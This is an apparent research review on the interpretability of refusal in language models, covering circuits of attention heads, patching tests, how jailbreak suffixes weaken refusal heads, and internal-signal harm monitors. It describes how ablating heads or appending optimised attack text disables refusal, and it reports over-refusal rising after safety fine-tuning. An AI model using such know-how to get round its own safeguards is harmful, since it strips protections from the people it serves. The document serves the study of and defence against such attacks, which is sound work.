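To refuse a harmful request, a chat model has to recognise the harm and then decline. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Some part of the network must therefore turn the harmfulness signal into the refusal signal. A ranked list of heads can't identify that part because it doesn't show the order in which the heads act.

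### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In a chat prompt, a few special tokens follow the user's last word, such as the bracketed marker that closes the user's turn in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a model may stop refusing a harmful prompt when this marker is missing, even though the request is the same. They therefore compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction with the stream at the last token of the whole prompt.

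Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so their mistakes are the most useful cases for separating harm from refusal. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, both kinds of mistake instead lay closer to requests that got the same response. The earlier position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model is about to refuse.

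Each position gives its own direction. In Llama-2 the cosine between the two is only about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction to the stream on a harmless prompt can make the model refuse, so refusal rates alone don't show that the directions have different functions. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues described what a user wanted, such as making a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the correct "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

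The result for the refusal direction is weaker than it looks, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. A direction that merely made such words more likely would also leave the answer at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' own summary, a reader asked whether this was really refusal, and the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal.

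Similar separations appear in newer models. Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies a multilingual model in which harmful and harmless prompts differ most at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing up to layer 18. The cosine between the two never exceeds 0.10. This suggests detection comes first, but doesn't identify the components that connect it to refusal.

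### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose removing head F in layer 10 lowers a model's refusal score from 10 to 4, and removing head G in layer 20 does the same. The two heads would rank equally, but G might only strengthen what F writes, or the two might write separate signals that a later MLP layer needs together. A researcher can tell these cases apart by removing F and measuring G's output, which falls in the first case and stays the same in the second.

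Ordinary patching can also miss parts of a circuit, depending on which run is patched into which. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with logic gates. If a later component needs signals from both heads F and G, F is necessary but not sufficient. Copying only F's output from a harmful run into a harmless one then does nothing, but replacing F's output in the harmful run with its output from the harmless run breaks the refusal. If either signal is enough, F is sufficient but not necessary, and the results are reversed.

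The best-known example of an ordered circuit concerns grammar. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They worked backwards from the output, starting with the heads that directly raised the score of "Mary", and found that these heads copied names from the sentence. Then they looked for heads that changed where the name-copying heads attended, and found some that steered attention away from the repeated name, "John". They continued in this way until they had a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

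For each step they used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths to a later component. This shows whether one head affects another without acting through a third. They also found backup heads that copy names only when the usual heads are disabled, so the circuit changes when researchers remove parts of it. Refusal is harder to trace because a model can decline in many ways, so no single next word is correct.

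### Four tests for a refusal circuit

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, proposes an ordered circuit for refusal and for political censorship, in which a gate head in the middle layers responds to a sensitive topic by writing a small signal, and amplifier heads in later layers strengthen it. The tests use pairs of prompts that match in form. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the sensitive prompts concern topics censored in China. One asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and its control asks what happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989. The main set has 120 such pairs on 15 topics. Frank tested Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B with a second set, which pairs 120 harmful requests with harmless ones.

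Frank first computes direct logit attribution, the part of an output token's score that comes straight from one component. The measure compares refusal words with the first meaningful word of the answer that the model gives to the control prompt. If $u_t$ is the vector that the final matrix uses to score token $t$, $R$ is a set of refusal tokens and $a$ is the first word of the answer, the comparison direction is:

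$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u_r - u_a$$

A head's attribution is the dot product of its rescaled output with $d$. If a head adds 0.30 to the average logit of the refusal words and 0.10 to the answer word's logit on the Tiananmen question, its attribution is 0.20. If it adds 0.12 and 0.07 on the Berlin Wall question, its attribution there is 0.05. The head therefore favours refusal by 0.15 more on the sensitive Tiananmen question. Like projection onto the refusal direction, this method misses heads that affect refusal only through later heads.

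The second test is a directional intervention. Frank finds the direction in a head's activation that best matches the model's signal of sensitive content, then subtracts five times the activation's component along that direction. A component of 2 becomes −8, so the intervention reverses and enlarges the signal instead of just removing it. Frank then checks whether the control answer has become more likely after the sensitive prompt.

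Interchange, the third test, is activation patching in both directions. It measures how surprising the control answer is to the model, as the average negative log-probability per token, $\ell$. After the control prompt $c$ the answer is natural, and after the sensitive prompt $s$ it is less so. For head $h$, necessity $N_h$ is the share of this gap that closes when the head's activation from the control run replaces its activation in the sensitive run. Sufficiency $S_h$ is the share that opens when the replacement goes the other way:

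$$N_h = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\,h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s)-\ell(c)}, \qquad S_h = \frac{\ell(c;\,h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s)-\ell(c)}$$

Frank averages the top and bottom of each fraction over all pairs before dividing. As an example, suppose the answer's average surprise is 1.00 after the control prompt and 3.00 after the sensitive one, a gap of 2.00:

| Head | Surprise after sensitive prompt, control activation inserted | Necessity | Surprise after control prompt, sensitive activation inserted | Sufficiency |
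|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.90 | 5% | 1.04 | 2% |
| G | 2.80 | 10% | 1.00 | 0% |

G has the higher necessity, but inserting its sensitive activation into the control run has no effect. The joint score multiplies the two averages and counts negative averages as zero, so F scores above zero and G scores zero. Frank would treat F as a candidate gate, able to start the process, and G as a candidate amplifier that depends on a signal from elsewhere.

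This reading of the scores is open to question. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a later component's stored output already reflects everything before it. A late head that simply passed on a stronger signal should therefore score high on sufficiency, because its stored output would contain that signal. Low sufficiency fits better with a head whose output works only in combination with others, so the scores alone can't put heads in order.

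The measure also doesn't isolate refusal. The control answer is about the Berlin Wall, so it may become more likely because a head has stopped carrying the topic of Tiananmen, rather than because the model is less likely to refuse. This is a serious concern for the results on Qwen3-8B, which refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts before any intervention, and eight of those refusals were about Tiananmen.

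The fourth test provides the evidence of the circuit's order. Frank sets the candidate gate's output to zero, reruns the model and measures the direct attribution of selected later heads. If those heads contribute less than before, they depend at least partly on the gate.

### The candidate gate in Qwen3-8B

The candidate is head 17 in layer 17. By direct attribution it ranks only 292nd of 1,152 heads, so a search limited to the top-ranked heads would have missed it. Its rank stays between 277th and 314th under four related definitions of refusal and answer words. The heads with the largest direct contributions are much deeper, in layers 28 to 35.

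The list is also unstable. Frank repeatedly drew new samples from the 24 prompt pairs used for discovery and compared the resulting top tens with the original. The average overlap (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.66. Two top-ten lists that share eight heads have an overlap of 0.67, so about two of the ten typically changed. The directional intervention produced a more stable ranking, with an overlap of 0.92. That ranking placed the candidate gate sixth, behind heads mostly in layers 22 and 23.

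Frank then ran interchange on the ten highest-ranked heads from the directional intervention. The candidate gate had the strongest joint score, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. To test for noise, Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results 10,000 times. None of the resulting scores reached the real one, even when Frank took the best of the ten heads each time. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be noise, but it is tiny, since swapping this head leaves almost 99% of the gap in place. Any of the 1,142 heads outside the top ten might also have scored higher.

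Removing the candidate gate weakened five of the six later heads Frank had selected. The largest relative drop was 26%, and head 7 in layer 22, the main proposed amplifier, lost 17%. The sixth head's contribution rose. For two of the five that fell, the 95% confidence interval came very close to zero. Frank also removed ten random heads at similar depths, using 20 prompt pairs. Almost any removal weakened the later heads somewhat, but removing the candidate gate weakened them more, by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for the random heads and 7.7% for the most disruptive of them.

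This is better evidence of a connection than a ranking, because it shows later heads changing in response to an earlier one. The connection may still be indirect, since the signal could pass through MLP layers.

### The same tests in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B

In the two smaller models the candidate gates have larger effects, and they also rank first in the directional intervention.

| Model | Heads in the model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Later heads weakened by its removal |
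|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.4% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 |

In both models, the later heads depend only partly on the gate. In Phi-4-mini, two of them didn't clearly weaken when the gate was removed. One contributed more to refusal, and the change in the other was too small to distinguish from zero. In Gemma-2-2B, the remaining later head also contributed slightly more.

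The Gemma comparison also included two heads in layers before the gate. These heads can't depend on the gate, but their measured contributions still changed a little. Frank attributes this to the model's final normalisation, which rescales every contribution when the total changes. The same rescaling could account for a small part of the drop in the later heads' contributions.

Frank screened nine other models, up to 72 billion parameters, with only the first three tests. The conference abstract of *How Alignment Routes* says that this screening detects the same pattern in all twelve models. Frank's current text claims less, and limits the full analysis to the three models in the table. This caution is justified because the screen chose the head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency, without requiring both to be positive. In Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the chosen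 head can't be a gate in Frank's sense because it is in the last layer, where there are no later heads for it to trigger.

Which head is chosen can also depend on how the search starts. In Llama-3.3-70B, direct attribution led to a head in layer 77 with a necessity of 1.3%. A different screen led to one in layer 26 with a necessity of 2.0%, but that head's average sufficiency was slightly negative.

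### From internal scores to written replies

A head can change other heads without changing what the model writes. Frank tested this in Phi-4-mini by generating replies to 120 harmful requests under each of six conditions. People who didn't know the condition judged whether the replies were refusals for 198 of the 720 replies, 33 per condition. The two main raters agreed on 194.

| Heads altered | Refusals out of 33 | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
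|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | |
| Candidate gate | 32 | −3 (−15 to +8) |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 | −9 (−24 to +3) |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 | −9 (−24 to +3) |
| Ten heads across layers | 8 | −76 (−87 to −56) |
| An older group of 26 heads | 14 | −58 (−73 to −38) |

Altering the gate alone had no clear effect, though the sample is too small to exclude a drop of several points. Altering ten heads across layers removed most refusals. Of the 15 prompts with scored replies in both conditions, 11 went from refusal to non-refusal and none went the other way. Influence on refusal in this model is evidently spread over several layers rather than controlled by a single gate.

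Frank decided to score only a subset of the replies after rating had begun, but chose them without looking at their text or labels, so the choice probably didn't favour any condition. None of the six conditions altered ten random heads, which is a bigger gap, and the labels don't separate coherent answers from the muddled text of a damaged model. Part of the drop may therefore have come from general damage to the model.

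Gemma-2-2B had the largest necessity score of the twelve models, but when Frank altered a whole group of its heads, refusals on 30 prompts fell only from 30 to 29, according to an automated check. Later heads in this model may depend on the gate, but that dependence may have little effect on whether the model refuses, perhaps because other components can produce the refusal.

A further comparison in Phi-4-mini supports the same conclusion. Across 96 replies, the change in an internal measure of the sensitive signal had a correlation of 0.43 with refusal, but most of this came from differences between the conditions. Once Frank removed those differences, the correlation was −0.09, with a wide interval around zero. The measure therefore couldn't predict which prompts the model would still refuse.

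### Detection before refusal in other models

Larger effects appear when researchers swap groups of heads. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model". It defines detection heads as those whose attention from the last prompt token moves most towards the harmful word, and refusal heads as those that write most strongly along a refusal direction while the model generates its reply.

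They then swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts and measured the refusal heads. In five of six models, inserting the neutral outputs into the harmful run closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contributions. Inserting the harmful outputs into the neutral run produced 39.4% to 70.6% of that gap. This is good evidence that detection heads affect refusal heads, because a shared earlier cause couldn't explain why changing one group's outputs changed the other's. The larger effect of inserting the harmful outputs suggests that the detection heads can supply much of the signal, but that other components supply part of it when they don't.

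Llama-3-8B was the exception, with only 0.7% and 18.2%. The gap between its harmful and neutral runs was also smaller. Chu and colleagues suggest that this model's pathway is more diffuse or that part of the signal bypasses it.

Removing MLP neurons that write along the refusal direction weakened the refusal heads more than removing detection heads did. An account of heads alone may therefore leave out the components that link them. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using Qwen3-8B, the same model in which Frank located a gate in layer 17 and amplifiers in layers 22 and 23. They replaced the attention outputs in layers 16 to 19 with those from the matching harmful or harmless prompt, which shifted the model's preference between refusal and compliance words. Then they restored either the original MLP outputs or the original attention outputs in layers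 20 to 23.

Restoring the MLP outputs removed 79.4% of the shift, while restoring the attention outputs removed none of it and if anything made it larger. The attention patch also changed the model's replies. In a related run on 100 harmless prompts, it raised refusals from 11 to 39, and they fell back to 14 when the researchers also restored later MLP outputs.

The location of the first patch fits Frank's account, since it includes layer 17, but the second step fits less well. If amplifier heads in layers 22 and 23 carried most of the signal onwards, restoring attention in those layers should have blocked much of the shift. Most of the signal may instead go through the MLP layers, with the heads as a side branch. But Weng and colleagues used harmful requests, while Frank used political questions, and the model may handle the two differently. The pathway also varies between models. In Llama-3.1-8B,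 restoring the later MLP outputs removed only 26.5% of the shift.

### Why one head seemed to matter so much in Llama-2

These effects are much smaller than the rise in attack success that Zhou and colleagues got by disabling a single head in Llama-2. In Phi-4-mini, altering the candidate gate changed one reply in 33.

Llama-2 may concentrate refusal in fewer heads, but the interventions also differ. The large effect came from flattening a head's attention, which may do general damage. Shrinking a head's output, which is closer to Frank's removal test, had a much weaker effect. The prompts also left out Llama-2's chat format, including the closing marker where refusal seems to form.

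Interchange would be a fairer test of the Llama-2 head, because it replaces the head's activation with one from a similar harmless prompt. If the model still refused after the swap, the flattening result would mostly reflect a disturbance early in the network. If it stopped refusing, Llama-2 would have something much closer to a single gate than any of the three models Frank analysed in full.

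## What the heads do when refusal fails

Most of the experiments so far disable refusal by changing the model, whereas a jailbreak changes only the prompt. Comparing the same heads on a refused request and on a jailbreak version of it shows which parts of the circuit stop responding and whether the model still represents the request as harmful.

### Important heads weaken under attack

One kind of jailbreak appends an optimised string of text to a harmful request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* tested this attack on eight heads selected by projection. The attack text made these heads write far less along the refusal direction, while random text had no comparable effect. The heads normally attend from the last token to the harmful request, but under attack their attention moved to the appended text. Since the attack doesn't alter any weights, the heads' OV circuits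 presumably work as before but receive different input.

Huang and colleagues found the same weakening under several kinds of attack. For each prompt, they added up the RDSHA scores of the top eight heads, and the total was consistently lower for jailbreak prompts than for the original requests. Different attacks weakened different heads. In Llama-2, one attack cut the score of head 1 in layer 12, which ranks near the top for every ordinary harmful prompt, to almost zero, but raised the score of head 15 in layer 16. Because the score ignores sign, the second head may have been writing against refusal. Heads chosen for high scores on one prompt will tend to score lower on any other, so a comparison with harmless added text would have helped here too.

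Huang and colleagues concluded that safety depends on too few heads. They fine-tuned the models on refusals while switching off a random half of the heads at each step, so that refusal could not depend on a small group. In three of four models, the rate of harmful replies under attack fell from 38–100% to at most 2%. In the fourth, Qwen-2, one attack still succeeded 21% of the time. The refusal rate for harmless but alarming prompts changed by less than three percentage points. However, they compared the results with the original models, not with models given the same extra training with all heads on, so the benefit may come partly from the additional refusal examples.

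### Tracing the refusal direction backwards

Projection misses early heads that affect refusal only through later ones. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, tried to include such heads by carrying the direction back through the OV circuits. If a head's OV matrix is $W$, its input is $x$ and the refusal direction is $r$, then:

$$(Wx)\cdot r = x \cdot (W^T r)$$

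The vector $W^T r$ is the direction the head has to read from its input to write towards refusal. Suppose $r$ is (0.6, 0.8) and a head copies the second coordinate of its input into the first coordinate of its output, discarding everything else. Then $W^T r$ is (0, 0.6). An input of (5, 2) produces the output (2, 0), whose projection onto $r$ is 1.2, and the dot product of (5, 2) with (0, 0.6) is also 1.2.

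The researchers sum these vectors over all heads in a layer to get the direction for the layer below, and repeat this down to the first layer. A head's score on a prompt is how far its output points along its layer's direction, measured at the end of the instruction.

The formula is a rough approximation for early heads. It leaves out MLP layers, normalisation and the residual stream's direct path, which carries an early head's output to later layers unchanged. As written, it includes only the part of an early head's output that later heads pass on in every layer along the way. The scores are a reasonable way to find candidates, but weak evidence of what an early head does.

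### Heads that fall and heads that rise

Yin, Han and Li scored each head on harmless prompts, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on attack versions of the same requests that it answered. They then measured how much the distributions of scores overlap. For two distributions with densities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the overlap is the area under both curves:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\, ds$$

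It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never meet. If scores can take only a few values, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose three heads, A, B and C, respond identically to harmless prompts and to refused requests but differ under attack. The table shows the share of prompts that get each score:

| Prompts | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average | Overlap with refused requests |
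|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Refused requests | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 | |
| Attack, head A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Attack, head B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Attack, head C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the smaller shares at each score are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0, which add up to an overlap of 0.3. This is below the researchers' cut-off of 0.5, so all three heads distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Head B's overlap of 0.9 means the attack hardly affects it. Heads A and C both have overlaps below the cut-off, but A's average drops under attack and C's rises.

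The researchers analysed only the layers up to the one that supplied the refusal direction, and found all three kinds of head:

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers analysed | 0 to 12 | 0 to 14 |
| Heads analysed | 416 | 480 |
| Suppressed under attack (like A) | 21 | 20 |
| Stable under attack (like B) | 80 | 43 |
| Stronger under attack (like C) | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while those that grow stronger are mostly in layers 5 to 12. When the researchers artificially suppressed the first group on ordinary harmful requests, both models stopped refusing most of them. Suppressing random heads had little effect. Real attacks could therefore plausibly work by suppressing these heads, though the researchers don't claim this is the only way.

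The counts depend heavily on the cut-off. In Llama-3-8B, a cut-off of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed heads and 8 strengthened ones, 0.6 gives 45 and 51, and 0.9 gives 207 of each. One would expect an even split if adding text to a prompt simply pushed some heads up and others down, so the existence of two groups isn't surprising in itself. Their separation into early and middle layers is more informative, and it recurs in Llama-3-70B, although only 40 successful attacks were available for that model.

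### Does the model still recognise the harm?

Yin, Han and Li call the strengthened heads "safety-aligned" and think they are an important source of a harm signal that survives the attack. To find out what drives them, they divided each head's score among the tokens it attends to. The words of the original request contributed little to either group, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The text added by the attack accounted for nearly all the difference between the groups, contributing about −1.5 to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones.

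This result weakens the case that the strengthened heads detect harm. They may respond to the unusual wording of an attack, regardless of the request inside it. Wrapping harmless requests in the same text would distinguish the two explanations. The stable heads are arguably better evidence that the model still recognizes harm during an attack, because their scores distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and barely change when the attack is added.

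The researchers also removed the strengthened heads during attacks and measured the average size of the refusal signal in later layers, ignoring its sign. It fell by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. The attacks had already reduced it by about 44% and 28%. A substantial signal therefore remains, but most of it seems to come from other components.

These findings come from 378 pairs of prompts for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. The researchers started with about 10,000 attack attempts and kept only the pairs where the model refused the original prompt and gave a harmful answer to the disguised version. The analysis uses a single refusal direction and leaves out MLP layers, which carry much of the refusal signal in some models. It also stops at layer 14 in Llama-2, so it misses the layer-16 heads that rank near the top under RDSHA.

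Other kinds of evidence also suggest that models can recognise harm without refusing. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examines text decoded from a medical model's internal state as it reads unsafe clinical requests. Similar safety concerns appeared in the 14 cases where the model refused and the 6 where it complied, but in those 6 no refusal formed. In *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), two diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over many steps, showed signs of refusal in 98% and 96% of the runs that ended in unsafe answers. The signs appeared in all the safe runs and lasted longer there. A detector that only checks whether such a signal ever appears would therefore be of little use in these models.

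### Reading the surviving signal

If a signal of harm remains inside the model when it complies, a monitor could use that signal. Yin, Han and Li built such a monitor without training any weights. It projects the outputs of many components onto the refusal direction and expresses each result in standard deviations from that component's average on harmless prompts. It keeps the components that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, averages the highest scores and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. Choosing the components and the threshold still requires labelled examples.

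The researchers measured the detector's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. A perfect score is 1. They averaged the score over the harmful and harmless classes, and then over ten datasets weighted by size. The detector scored 0.888 with Llama-3-8B but only 0.752 with Llama-2-7B. WildGuard, a separate model trained to classify harmful text, scored 0.880.

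The detector's narrow lead over WildGuard comes mainly from ordinary user conversations. WildGuard did better on all three attack datasets, scoring 0.970 to the detector's 0.964 on the largest. By comparison, the models' own refusals, counted as flags, score 0.797 in Llama-3-8B and 0.664 in Llama-2-7B. Both models evidently contain information about harm that their refusals don't fully reflect.

False alarms are a serious problem, however. The Llama-3-8B detector wrongly flagged 58% of harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, though the model itself refused 67% of them. The detector also provides little evidence about any small group of heads, because in Llama-3-8B it averages 875 of 1,055 candidate components. Some of the 1,055 candidates must not be heads, since the model has only 1,024. *AISA* (2026) gives more support to a role for heads in particular, since attention-head outputs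 gave the best safety signal of several places in the network.

### Heads that work against refusal

Refusal may also fail because other heads compete with it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* attributes the failure to an instruction to answer with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test. Removing the heads that drive the choice of letter raised a measure of refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while removing random heads from the same layers left it nearly unchanged. The effect is specific to those heads but small, so most of the suppression must have another source.

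Competition of this kind could matter more in reasoning models. To follow refusal through the chain of thought, Yin, Leong and colleagues used their linear probe, which estimates the probability of refusal from the last layer's activation $h$ at one token:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and training determines $w$ and $b$. The researchers used 256 examples, a mix of harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. They took each activation from the end of the marker that closes the reasoning. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples, and the researchers then applied it to every token.

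In poorly aligned models, the score rose as the model read and reasoned, then levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It dropped sharply at the marker that closes the reasoning, just before the answer. Safer models showed little or no drop. The researchers call this drop the "refusal cliff" and conclude that poorly aligned models develop a tendency to refuse but lose it just before answering.

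The probe can't fully support that conclusion. Like the refusal direction, it may mix harm with refusal, because every harmful prompt in its training data led to a refusal and every harmless one to an answer. A high score in the middle of the reasoning might therefore mean only that the reasoning is about something dangerous. The probe was also trained only on the closing marker, so its low scores there are more trustworthy than its high scores earlier.

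To find what causes the drop, the researchers passed each head's output at the closing marker through the probe separately. This identified the small group of refusal-lowering heads whose removal cut attack success to below 10%. They selected that group with a 3% cut-off, and silencing the larger group selected at 10% more than doubled the refusal score. They describe no comparison with random heads, and they warn that silencing too many heads can make the output collapse, so part of the improvement could come from damage to the model.

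### A repair with 700 examples

Yin, Leong and colleagues don't recommend removing heads as a practical fix, partly because the same heads may serve other tasks. Instead, they use the drop in refusal score to choose training data. For each of about 40,000 safety examples, they subtract the final refusal score from the level it reached during the reasoning, then fine-tune only on the 700 examples with the largest difference. The table gives attack success after training for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they learned from its reasoning. The 8B model is built on Llama and the 7B model on Qwen.

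| Training examples | Direct requests, 8B | Direct requests, 7B | Adversarial prompts, 8B | Adversarial prompts, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All, about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,616 chosen by a judge model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples give most of the benefit of the full set, with a slightly smaller loss on a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. But the table doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it doesn't show that the size of the drop makes an example useful. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same two models after training on STAR-1, a different set of 1,000 curated examples. Attack success on another benchmark fell from 37.3% to 0.3% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 0.2% in the 7B model, so a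 small set can work without this selection method. But the over-refusal rate rose from 5.2% to 25.2% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 41.6% in the 7B model. Yin, Leong and colleagues don't report this rate for their own repair.

### When does a reasoning model decide?

Yang and colleagues also place the drop at a different point, the first generated token. They compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal directions derived from the chat models' safety heads. The two kinds of model looked similar while reading a harmful prompt, but the reasoning model's refusal signal fell at that first token. Some of this fall may have little to do with safety, because the 8B model shows a similar one on harmless prompts, and these models nearly always begin their reasoning with a word like "Okay", even when they go on to refuse. Still, making the reasoning begin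 with the word "Safety" cut attack success from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, likewise found that small differences in the opening sentence can determine whether distilled models refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, labelled each prompt by whether the model finally refused and scored harmful and harmless prompts separately. Their probe therefore couldn't score well just by detecting harm, which was the main weakness of the earlier probe. It used the activation at the first reasoning token and ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations rarely changed whether it refused.

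If the distilled models behave the same way, the late drop mostly reflects a decision made much earlier. Yin, Leong and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which is evidence against this. Ri and colleagues studied other models, so both accounts could be right. Training their kind of probe on the distilled models would help show whether the first token already predicts which harmful prompts will end in a sharp drop.

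## Splitting attention outputs into features and linking them

The rankings and circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads. This is a limitation because a head can do several jobs or share a job with other heads. Sparse autoencoder features are a smaller unit that researchers can trace back to heads and link into circuits. Most methods for doing this date from 2024 and come from work on very small models and tasks unrelated to safety.

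### Why a head is often the wrong unit

Head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small performs at least two unrelated tasks. It copies digits from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and it helps complete the random-looking strings at the end of some web links. Kissane and colleagues built a test set for each task and removed the layer's heads one at a time. Removing head 2 reduced performance the most on both sets.

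The estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2's heads have several roles comes from reading the ten features most closely tied to each of its 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads. This number depends on judgement, since a head that tracks several topics could be said to have one role or many. Ten features is also a small sample, so some of the 14 heads may have other roles that it missed.

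Conversely, several heads can share a function. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which". Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variation in its activation, so removing one head at a time could lead researchers to underestimate the importance of all three. In larger models, many more heads can share a function. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version trained further to use fewer attention connections. In one experiment, the ordinary model needed more than forty heads where the sparse version needed five. Over ten test graphs, the ordinary model needed on average 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse version to account for 90% of the attribution.

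### An autoencoder for a whole attention layer

For each layer, Kissane and colleagues concatenated the heads' weighted averages of value vectors, taken before the output matrix maps them into the residual stream, and trained one SAE on the resulting vectors. In GPT-2 Small, 12 heads with 64 numbers each give a vector of 768 numbers.

An SAE trained on the joint vector can keep a feature whole when several heads produce it together, and each slice of the feature's dictionary direction belongs to one head. Training a separate SAE for each head would split such a feature up. An SAE trained after the output matrices would keep it whole, but by then the model has added the heads' outputs together, so no part of a dictionary direction belongs to a particular head.

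To test the SAEs, the researchers replaced a layer's attention output with the SAE's reconstruction of it. In GPT-2 Small, this recovered 76% to 99% of the prediction performance that the model loses when the layer's attention output is set to zero. The researchers also sampled 30 features per layer and could interpret about 80% of them. For one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, the reconstruction recovered 75% of the lost performance, and they could interpret 66% of the sampled features.

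### Which heads and tokens produce a feature

There are two ways to trace a feature to heads. The first uses only the SAE's weights. Feature $i$ has a decoder direction $d_i$, and $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of it that belongs to head $k$. The head's share is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

This weight-based share is the same for every prompt. The second method, direct feature attribution, measures where the feature's activation comes from on one prompt. The SAE's encoder computes the activation by taking the dot product of the joint vector with an encoder vector $w_i$, which also has one slice per head. If head $k$ attends to source token $s$ with weight $A_{k,s}$ and the token's value vector is $v_{k,s}$, then:

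$$w_i \cdot z = \sum_k w_{i,k} \cdot z_k = \sum_k \sum_s A_{k,s}\,(w_{i,k} \cdot v_{k,s})$$

Here $z$ is the joint vector and $z_k$ is the slice from head $k$. Each term in the double sum is one head's contribution from one token.

Suppose a layer has three heads, the only source tokens are "build" and "bomb", and the feature is active on requests for weapons. The slices of its decoder direction have lengths 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Head 1's encoder slice is (1, 2) and its value vector for "bomb" is (1, 2), so their dot product is 5. The head gives "bomb" an attention weight of 0.8, which makes the contribution 4.0. The table gives all six contributions:

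| Head | Share by weights | From "build" | From "bomb" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | −0.5 |
| All | 100% | −0.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

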